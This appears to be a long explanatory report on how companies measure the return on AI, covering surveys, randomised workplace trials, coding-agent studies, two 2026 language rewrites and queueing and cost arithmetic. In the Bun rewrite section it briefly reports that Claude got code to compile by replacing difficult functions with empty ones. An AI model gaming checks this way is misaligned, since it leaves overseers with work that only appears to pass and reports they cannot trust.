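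Those five figures average 28%, but the share of companies that have measured any return must be at least 38%, and could be much higher if different companies measured different things. Some respondents were data engineers and IT managers, who may not know what the finance department has calculated. Komprise attributes the lack of measured returns partly to badly organised data, a problem its products address.

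The figure was much higher in a Wharton School survey a year earlier, in which 72% of business leaders said they had a structured process for tracking returns, with metrics such as productivity, profitability and throughput, CFO Dive reports. A leader could say yes if they tracked only the number of reports written per week and never subtracted costs. Similarly, Deloitte Canada (2026) found that 88% of leaders were confident they could measure AI's ROI, but not that they had measured it.

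In the October 2026 edition of Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, 71% said they tracked total spending on running AI models, but only 44% tracked the cost per unit of use. A company can't calculate an ROI without knowing the cost, so the 29% who didn't report tracking the total can't have a complete ROI figure for any AI they pay for by use. Companies that know only the total will struggle to tell whether a particular project earns a return. Deloitte, which sells advice on controlling these costs, recommends tracing them down to the token.

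There doesn't seem to be an official survey that asks firms what they compared their results with, though one would be better evidence. The UK's technology department, DSIT, asks businesses for their own judgement of how AI has affected their revenue and productivity. Together, the surveys from Wharton, Komprise and Deloitte suggest that many large companies track something, but fewer compare the benefit with the full cost. Probably very few also have a control group.

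### A trial in customer support

Customer support is a good place to measure a return because companies already record what each case costs. A sound trial has five parts.

1. Record a baseline. For at least a few months before the tool arrives, the company notes the cost per case for every team.
2. Choose the teams by lottery. If managers pick them, or teams volunteer, the keenest or best-run teams will get the tool first, and they might have improved anyway.
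3. Count all the costs, including licences, tokens, training, the work of connecting the tool to other systems, and the time that staff spend checking its answers.
4. Follow a business outcome, such as the cost of solving a customer's problem, and not the number of replies that AI drafted.
5. Decide in advance how long the trial will last and what result would end the project.

Suppose every team spends $10.00 to handle a case at the start. After six months, the cost per case, excluding the tool, is as follows:

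| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with AI | $10.00 | $8.50 | −$1.50 |
| Teams without AI | $10.00 | $9.20 | −$0.80 |
| Effect of AI | | | −$0.70 |

The cost per case also fell for the teams without AI, perhaps because the company rewrote its help pages or customers had simpler complaints. The teams with AI would have benefited in the same way, so AI accounts for only the remaining $0.70 per case. On one million cases a year, it saves $700,000, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have put the saving at $1.5 million.

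The company still has to subtract the cost of the tool, and the choice of comparison can decide whether the project looks profitable.

| Annual cost of the tool | ROI from before and after | ROI from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 200% | 40% |
| $1,000,000 | 50% | −30% |

For any cost between $700,000 and $1.5 million, the simple comparison would show a profit on a project that loses money.

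The measurement also has to include repeat contacts, because some customers will write again if the AI closes their cases too quickly. Suppose that happens in 5% more cases than in the other teams, and each repeat costs another $8.50. The cost of solving a problem then rises by about $0.43, which reduces the saving from $0.70 to about $0.28. At that rate, even the $500,000 tool would lose money.

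Fixing the end date matters because results fluctuate. A standard statistical test has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. If managers run the test at five points during the trial and stop as soon as it shows an effect in either direction, that chance rises to about 14%. They can still stop early if costs pass a limit, provided that they set the limit beforehand and somebody can enforce it. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use after costs passed an approved limit.

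Researchers have run trials of this kind at several companies, though most companies never try.

### Why companies skip the trial

Companies measure other things partly because returns take a long time to appear. In a 2025 Deloitte survey, most respondents said a typical use of AI took two to four years to produce a satisfactory ROI, and only 6% reported payback in under a year. Companies normally expect a technology investment to pay for itself in seven to twelve months. An executive who approves a project now may have another job by the time the result is known. Delay is a weaker excuse in customer support, where the cost per case is available every month, than in the design of new products.

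Many companies are also too small for a precise answer. Suppose the company in the example has 20 support teams and gives the tool to ten. A team's cost per case changes over six months for all kinds of reasons unrelated to AI, and the standard deviation of these changes is $0.60. The standard error of the estimated effect is then

0.60 × √(2/10) = $0.27.

With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.14 to $1.26, or from $140,000 to $1.26 million a year. A tool that costs $500,000 could have lost money or made a large profit. Ruling out a loss with 95% confidence would take about 70 teams in each group, if the estimate stayed at $0.70.

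A company doesn't need that much certainty to make a decision, however. If it knew nothing else about the tool, these results would imply about a 77% chance that the tool more than pays for itself. The company had no such estimate before the trial, and many executives approve projects with much worse odds.

A company could get a more precise estimate by randomly choosing individual employees, instead of whole teams, to receive the AI tool, but this makes spillovers more likely. Employees without the tool may copy AI-written answers from colleagues who have it, so their costs fall too and the trial understates the benefit. Using teams at different sites reduces this problem. The trial can also overstate the benefit if employees with AI take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to everyone else. Assigning cases at random prevents this.

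AI tools also change while a trial is running. If a supplier replaces the model in the third month, the final result is an average of two products. The comparison is still fair, because the teams without AI worked through the same six months, but it may be a poor guide to the version on sale next year. A company can instead introduce the tool to all teams in a random order, keep a few without it for longer, and check whether the gap between teams with and without it grows after each new model. Because models improved so quickly in 2026, a company that did this would have learned much more than one that ran a single trial.

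Some managers have nothing to gain from measuring the return. The manager who bought the support tool can report a saving of $1.5 million if nobody runs a trial, and $700,000 at most if somebody does. If the trial shows a loss, shareholders benefit because the company stops paying for the tool, but the manager has to explain the purchase. A finance department with no stake in the project is more likely to run the trial honestly. The manager is more likely to cooperate if the company agrees beforehand not to hold a bad project against the person who started it when it is stopped.

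## What controlled studies of AI at work have found

Most experiments on AI at work have found that it makes people faster, improves their work, or both. But the experiments usually follow one kind of task for a few hours or months, and very few measure profit. Many also tested models that no company would choose today, because a careful study can take years to reach a journal.

### Customer support

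*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. The company's AI tool, built on a model from the GPT-3 family, read customers' messages and suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who didn't yet.

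The tool helped workers resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. At that rate, 87 workers could resolve as many issues as 100 did before.

Novices gained the most. In the 2023 working-paper version, the average gain was 14%, but novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34%. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. This is probably because the tool had learned from the conversations of the company's best workers, so it gave novices advice that the experts didn't need.

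A company should therefore check what share of its staff are novices before it uses the 15% figure. If novices gain 34% and everyone else gains nothing, a department with 60% novices would gain about 20%, and one with 30% novices would gain about 10%.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, similarly reports signs that AI can disrupt how top customer service agents work. Giving everyone the same tool may be a mistake if it interrupts people who already know the answer.

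The tool in the 2020–21 rollout only made suggestions to a person. Companies can now buy AI agents that answer customers and close cases by themselves. There seems to be no published trial of such agents on a similar scale, so the 15% gain is a poor forecast of their effect on productivity.

### Consulting and business advice

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 BCG consultants for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

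About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and scored about 40% higher on quality. The weaker consultants improved most.

The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this case to mislead the model. The spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but interview notes showed that answer was wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it.

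A 2026 model might well solve that case, so the result is weak evidence about which tasks AI fails at now. GPT-4 also wrote convincing advice whether or not the advice was right, and some experienced consultants accepted it when it was wrong. That danger may persist with newer models, which make fewer mistakes but which people may also check less.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran another experiment in 2024 with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced product ideas that judges rated about as highly as those of two-person teams without it. The experiment lasted one day and measured the quality of proposals, so it can't show whether any of the products would have sold.

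Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp. On average, revenue and profit didn't change. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse.

This is the reverse of the pattern in customer support. A support worker gets a suggested reply to a specific question, while a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, and a struggling owner may lack the judgement to do that. An employer can't assume AI will always help its weakest staff.

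### Office software

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals to write short documents such as press releases. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second document. They took about 40% less time than the rest, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The tasks suited ChatGPT because they took less than half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular company.

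The effect was much smaller when people used AI in their real jobs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a chatbot to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs.

In the second half of the six-month experiment, workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which would have benefited more from a finding that Copilot increased output.

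The figures came from software records, so they didn't depend on workers' memories. But these records can't show whether the emails were good or what people did with the two hours.

Two British government evaluations of Copilot, both covering the last three months of 2024, seem to contradict each other. The Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants and reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that time savings were making its staff more productive.

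The Government Digital Service asked users how much time they thought they had saved, and had no control group to check their answers against. The 26 minutes they reported is about 6% of a civil servant's working day, so a user who forgot to subtract the time spent correcting drafts could easily report a saving that didn't exist.

The Department for Business and Trade also asked staff to record the time they saved in diaries, but it compared some Copilot users with non-users on set tasks as well. The users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time they saved on emails was tiny. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than non-users, even though staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on this work.

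The two evaluations also judged success differently, one by minutes saved and the other by evidence that the saved time had led to more or better work, so they could be quoted accurately in support of opposite decisions about Copilot. Dillon and colleagues' experiment suggests that both conclusions could be right. Its office workers saved two hours a week, or 24 minutes a day, which is close to the civil servants' estimate, but they did not complete more tasks.

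All these trials tested software that drafted and summarised text on request, so they provide little evidence about agents that can gather figures from several systems and prepare a whole report.

### Software development

Programmers are the most studied group, partly because their work leaves detailed records. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises early experiments with GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues. At the time, Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Google later ran a trial with its own engineers.

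The research organisation METR has run three more controlled studies. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two, and *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes the latest.

| Experiment | Date of data | AI tool | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | GitHub Copilot | 95 freelance programmers | 56% less time on one small task |
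| Cui and colleagues | Began in 2022 and 2023 | GitHub Copilot | 4,867 programmers at three companies | 26% more completed tasks |
| Google | 2024 | Three AI coding features | 96 Google engineers | About 21% less time on one complex task |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | February to June 2025 | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 16 experienced open-source programmers | 19% more time |
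| Becker and colleagues, second trial | From August 2025 | Newer tools, including the agents Claude Code and Codex | 57 open-source programmers | 18% less time for returning participants, 4% less for new ones |
| METR, pilot | Published November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 | People assigned to one of the two models | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

Peng and colleagues' programmers took 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it. That is 56% less time, so they could do more than twice as much work per hour. *Engineering Signals* calls the same result a 55.8% productivity increase, but that figure is the reduction in time, which is less than half of the gain in output per hour.

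These freelancers also programmed a simple web server from scratch, which is unusually easy for AI. Cui and colleagues studied people doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gains were concentrated among junior programmers, while senior programmers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain.

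The 26% average is uncertain even with almost 5,000 participants, because programmers' output varies so much from week to week. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues measured output mainly by counting pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a programmer submits for approval. If Copilot led people to submit the same work in smaller batches, the count would rise even though they produced no more software.

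The 16 programmers in METR's first trial worked on mature projects with which they had an average of five years' experience, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

Developers working in their own code took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They already knew where to look and what a good change would look like, so they had little to gain from the AI's suggestions but still had to read them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions.

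The study was a fair test of early-2025 tools in conditions that didn't favour them, but its result no longer describes what agents do for programmers in late 2026.

### Why programmers misjudged their own speed

Before they began, the programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but it had increased the time they needed by 19%.

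Suppose one of the programmers spent 71 minutes on a task with AI. By the programmers' average estimate, it would have taken 89 minutes without AI, but the experiment's results suggest it would have taken 60.

People who use AI for a task can see how long it took, but they have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. A programmer may remember the function that AI wrote in ten seconds and forget the half hour spent debugging it. Waiting for an answer also takes less effort than writing code, so an hour with AI may feel shorter than an hour without it.

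This error of 39 percentage points was measured in only 16 people, so it can't simply be subtracted from every estimate of time saved. But the British civil servants who reported faster data analysis seem to have made a similar mistake, and companies get the same kind of guess when they ask their staff how many hours AI saves.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's second trial had more trouble recruiting programmers than the first. By late 2025, many programmers liked their AI agents so much that they didn't want to risk losing them for half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

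Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did join told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If the programmer submits only the first six, the experiment will find a saving of 10%.

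Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one participant finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, work without AI would look faster than it was. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard for them to report how long each task took.

The measured time savings were therefore probably too low. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

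Both intervals include zero, so the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference. It weakened the case for repeating the "19% slower" figure but didn't produce a reliable replacement. METR thinks programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose).

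Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the other model achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a single task with a clear numerical score, a kind of work that suits agents well. The pilot also doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. But few software companies are still deciding whether to use AI. Many have to decide whether a better model is worth a higher price, and this design addresses that question directly.

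Researchers can also study companies that adopted AI at different times, which avoids asking anyone to give it up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies. They found that both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the amount of finished software rose by less.

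This design is weaker than a lottery because companies choose when to adopt and may hire or reorganise at the same time. But it covers a much larger amount of ordinary work than any of the experiments, and it includes the effect on colleagues who have to check the code.

### Two large rewrites in 2026

The most striking accounts of what agents can do come from single projects with no control group. Two of the best documented are rewrites, in which a team translates an existing program into another programming language. Software companies have long avoided rewrites because they can take years and leave customers with a program that does the same thing as before.

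Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage much of the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun in May into Rust, a language that prevents many of those mistakes automatically.

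1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and at least two others looked for mistakes.
4. The copies worked through about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.
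5. They ran Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, and fixed the code until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

Sumner watched for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the company's own account, and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the costs. GitHub replaced one component at a time, in 128 pull requests, and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

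| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Human work | One engineer supervising | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus teammates' work |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
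| Commercial interest | Anthropic, which sells Claude, owns Bun | GitHub sells Copilot |

GitHub advertised its project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Stephen Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the software to other programs. The usual account of the project's cost leaves out their time.

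### What a case without a control group can show

These projects show that agents can translate half a million lines of working software in less than two weeks, which an executive could reasonably have doubted before. One success is enough to show that this is possible, and the GitHub project makes it hard to dismiss Bun as a fluke.

The cases also give good evidence of a large gain in speed, even though each engineer only estimated what the work would have taken without AI. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, three engineers working for a year would cost $750,000, while the AI and 11 days of Sumner's time cost about $176,000. The saving would disappear only if Sumner's estimate were more than four times too high, and even then three engineers would have needed about 12 weeks, compared with Sumner's 11 days.

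METR's first trial showed that programmers can be badly wrong about AI, but not nearly wrong enough to explain Sumner's estimate. A control group matters most when the claimed effect is small, so if Sumner had reported finishing only 20% sooner, the estimate would have been very weak evidence.

The return is much less certain than the speed. Sumner writes that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. Anthropic therefore spent $176,000 on something it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving $574,000. The ROI is 70% if a more reliable Bun is worth $300,000 to the company and −43% if it's worth $100,000, but Sumner doesn't put a value on it.

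Epoch AI, a research institute, makes a similar point about estimating AI's benefit from how much code engineers produce with it. The time they would have needed to write the same code themselves is only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI they would have built less or something different.

A rewrite also continues to cost money after the new code is in place. The $165,000 covers only the work before the team adopted the new version. It excludes 11 rounds of security review and the work of fixing 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced. Jovanović notes that at GitHub no human read all 800,000 lines. This may be harmless if the tests are good, but nobody can know for years what either program will cost to maintain.

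It is also hard to tell which improvements came from the rewrite. Bun's Linux version shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes, but the initial translation accounted for only 6.8 of those 18 megabytes, and most of the rest came from changes the team made afterwards. The new version also fixes 128 bugs, some of which the team might have fixed in Zig with the same agents.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, describes Sumner's early approach to programming as fast and experimental, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Andrew Kelley created Zig, so he has a reason to defend it. Still, if the old code was poor, a careful clean-up might have brought some of the rewrite's benefits without a change of language.

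Other companies can't assume their projects would go as well. Engineer's Codex explains that rewrites suit agents because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, though agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun also had exceptionally thorough tests. An insurer with a 20-year-old claims system and few tests would have no reliable way to check the agents' work, and usually no engineer who had written the original.

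Companies also have little reason to publish failed rewrites, so these two cases have the same weakness as the success stories in management books.

A company with many similar programs to rewrite could get better evidence by drawing lots to decide which ones its agents translate first.

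## Why hours saved may not become profit

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, while 37% attributed any operating profit to it. The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A company pays its staff for the whole day whether or not AI frees an hour of it.

### Where a saved hour goes

Suppose AI saves a claims handler at an insurer one hour. The effect on profit depends on how the handler or the insurer uses that hour.

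| Use of the hour | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| More output | Profit rises if customers want the extra output |
| Fewer staff | Costs fall once the insurer cuts overtime or leaves a vacancy unfilled |
| Better quality | Profit may rise later, if fewer mistakes mean fewer lost customers |
| Other work | Depends on whether that work was worth doing |
| Checking the AI's output | None, because the hour was never free |
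| Rest | None, unless rested staff make fewer mistakes or stay longer |

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) tried to find out which of these is most common. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, with funding from the Bank of Korea, where both work. People who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had reduced their working time by 3.8% on average. These users also estimated their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so those who saved the most time did not report noticeably more output than those who saved none.

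Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as rest during working hours. Their figures only partly support this, because the share of work time that users spent resting rose by 1.3 percentage points, well under half of the time they said they had saved. Workers also had to guess both numbers, and random errors in the guesses would weaken any real correlation. Still, the survey does not support the assumption that every saved hour becomes output.

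Saved time that doesn't increase output may still be worth something to an employer. Workers who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even if their output hadn't changed, and satisfied staff may be less likely to resign. A company could check its resignation records before counting this as a benefit.

### The conversion rate

Consider a company that gives a chatbot to 1,000 employees. Each saves two hours a week for 46 weeks, and an hour of their time costs the company $60. On paper, the saving is

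1,000 × 2 × 46 × $60 = $5.52 million.

The programme costs $1.36 million, made up of $360,000 for licences and $1 million for training, support and connecting the chatbot to other software. The ROI appears to be (5.52 − 1.36) / 1.36, or 306%.

This calculation counts the full value of the saved working time as a benefit. The conversion rate is the share of that value that becomes extra output, lower cost or higher revenue. If it is 20%, the benefit is $1.10 million and the ROI is (1.10 − 1.36) / 1.36, or about −19%.

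The company breaks even when

conversion rate × 5.52 = 1.36,

which gives a rate of 24.6%, or about 25%.

| Conversion rate | Benefit | ROI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.55m | −59% |
| 20% | $1.10m | −19% |
| 25% | $1.38m | 1% |
| 50% | $2.76m | 103% |
| 100% | $5.52m | 306% |

The same method works for any claim about saved time. If the apparent ROI is 100%, the apparent benefit is twice the cost, so half of that benefit must be real for the project to break even.

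The 1,000 employees save 92,000 hours a year, the annual work of 50 people at 40 hours a week for 46 weeks. To break even through lower staff costs alone, the company would need to employ 13 fewer people. If 100 people leave each year anyway, it could do this without layoffs by not replacing 13 of them. To break even in the first year, however, it would need to leave about 25 vacancies unfilled, because people leave throughout the year and each vacancy saves only half a year's pay on average.

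Saved hours are hard to turn into lower staff costs when they are spread over 1,000 different jobs. If an accountant leaves, the legal department can't use its two spare hours a week to do the accounts. Cutting costs is much easier when the savings are concentrated in one large team doing similar work.

The profit from a saved hour can also exceed the wage paid for it. A law firm that pays a lawyer $60 an hour and charges clients $300 gains far more than $60 from a saved hour if it has clients waiting, but nothing if it has too few clients to fill the hour.

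There seems to be no reliable estimate of the average conversion rate, so 20% is only an illustration. In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, office workers saved two hours a week on email but did not complete more tasks, which suggests that a low rate is possible.

### Bottlenecks

AI usually speeds up one step of a longer process. If a step takes 30% of the total time and AI doubles its speed, the process takes

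0.70 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.85

of the original time, a reduction of 15%. Even if AI did the step instantly, the reduction would be only 30%.

If the same people do every step, a 15% reduction in the time per case lets them handle about 18% more cases. But if other people do the next step and have no spare time, output doesn't rise. Suppose an insurer has 20 handlers who together draft 100 decisions a day, and 10 supervisors who together can approve 100. With AI, the handlers draft 200. The supervisors still approve 100, so the pile of unapproved decisions grows by 100 a day.

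The insurer could fix this by training five of the handlers as supervisors. The remaining 15 would draft 150 decisions a day, and the 15 supervisors could approve them all. Output would rise by 50% with the same staff, but only because the insurer had changed people's jobs as well as buying software.

Software development offers good evidence of bottlenecks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 programmers who adopted AI with similar programmers a year earlier. Those who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more finished releases.

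More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, shows how much this matters. If A is what AI contributes and H is human effort, then

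output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an infinitely large A would raise output by only 26% unless people also got more done.

A company can sometimes ease a bottleneck by lowering its standards. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and found that it reached the goal in the tenth month. By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

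Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment dropped from 39% to 21%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of the changes, so the automated reviews may have been good enough. But some faults take years to appear, and He and colleagues didn't measure whether the company earned more from the extra code.

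Faster work can even make customers wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain this with a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T])).

Here λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, E[T] is the average time per case, and E[T²] is the average squared time, which rises sharply if a few cases take very long.

Suppose a specialist takes an hour to handle each claim. With AI, checking a claim takes half an hour, but one claim in 20 contains a mistake that later takes eight more hours to fix. The average time per claim falls to 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9 hours.

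| Claims arriving per 100 hours | Average wait without AI | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.0 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 98 | 24.5 hours | 16.0 hours |

At 80 claims per 100 hours, AI cuts the average handling time by 10% but almost triples the wait, because each long repair delays the claims behind it. At 98 claims, the specialist has almost no spare time, and the 10% saving shortens the wait more than the long repairs lengthen it. At 110 claims, the queue would grow without limit unless the specialist used AI for more than 91% of claims.

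Bartolucci and Vivo also show that reviewers with long queues have good reason to check less of the AI's work, as happened at the software company. Their result comes from a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how often AI lengthens queues in practice. A company can find out whether it has these problems by recording waiting times and repairs along with the time each task takes.

### Workslop

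Colleagues do some of the work of correcting AI output. Harvard Business Review's *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025) introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but is too poor to be useful. The article reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees by Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching and training. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case.

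From these answers and respondents' salaries, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month. For a company with 10,000 employees, of whom 41% receive workslop, that comes to

10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 = $9.15 million a year.

The $186 is therefore the cost for each employee who receives workslop. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* applies it to every worker, which would make the total $22 million.

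In the example with 1,000 employees, workslop would cost about $915,000 a year. Subtracting that from the $5.52 million of saved time raises the break-even conversion rate from 25% to 30%.

The estimate relies on recipients' guesses about whether a colleague had used AI and their memory of how long the repair took. It also has no baseline. As Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out, employees were writing bad memos and slides long before AI, so some of the $915,000 isn't a new cost. BetterUp also has an interest in the result. It describes workslop as a leadership problem next to an advertisement for its own platform, which it says is built to solve that problem.

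The senders' answers are more convincing, because people rarely exaggerate their own bad work. In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. The paper attributes this to overwork and vague orders to use AI. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive, but the explanation fits what engineers have said about usage targets.

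Other surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond BetterUp's respondents. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of the 299 people who answered said they had to deal with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Some of that time went to ordinary review they would have done anyway. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 19%, described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it.

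How much recipients lose is still uncertain, but companies can easily miss the loss. If they ask employees only how much time their own AI tools save, they will count the sender's saving but not the recipient's loss.

### Gains that go to customers

A company can turn every saved hour into lower costs and still make no more profit, because competition may force it to lower its prices. Suppose several translation agencies charge $100 for a document that costs them $90 to produce, and AI reduces that cost to $70, including the tool. If competition then pushes the price down to $80, each agency still earns $10 per document.

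| Agency | Price | Cost | Profit per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agency before AI | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| The first to adopt AI | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Any adopter, once most have adopted and prices have fallen | $80 | $70 | $10 |
| One that never adopts | $80 | $90 | −$10 |

The first agency to use the AI tool earns an extra $20 per document until the others catch up. After that, the whole $20 goes to customers through lower prices. The tool is still worth $20 per document to the agency's owners, because without it the agency would lose $10 on each document instead of earning $10. But an agency that compares its profit with the year before AI will see no change and conclude that the tool achieved nothing.

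Menkhoff's experiment with German firms suggests that competition pushes prices down in this way, but this effect doesn't excuse every unprofitable project. If AI hasn't lowered the agency's costs, the agency can't match its competitors' prices, and buying the tool only adds to its losses.

How long the first company keeps its advantage depends on how easily others can copy it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, notes that fierce competition between model developers has made AI tools cheap and widely available (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*). That lowers costs for both the agency and its rivals. A company is more likely to keep the gain if it has data that others can't buy, or contracts that fix its prices for several years.

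Customers may demand a lower price even before competitors offer one. In interviews reported in *From Producing to Validating* (2026), freelancers say clients now hire them to correct AI-generated work and pay less than they did for original work. The paper also cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of equal quality because they thought it had taken less effort. The interviews are from a study still in progress, so it isn't clear how common the freelancers' experience is.

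### Complementary investment and the J-curve

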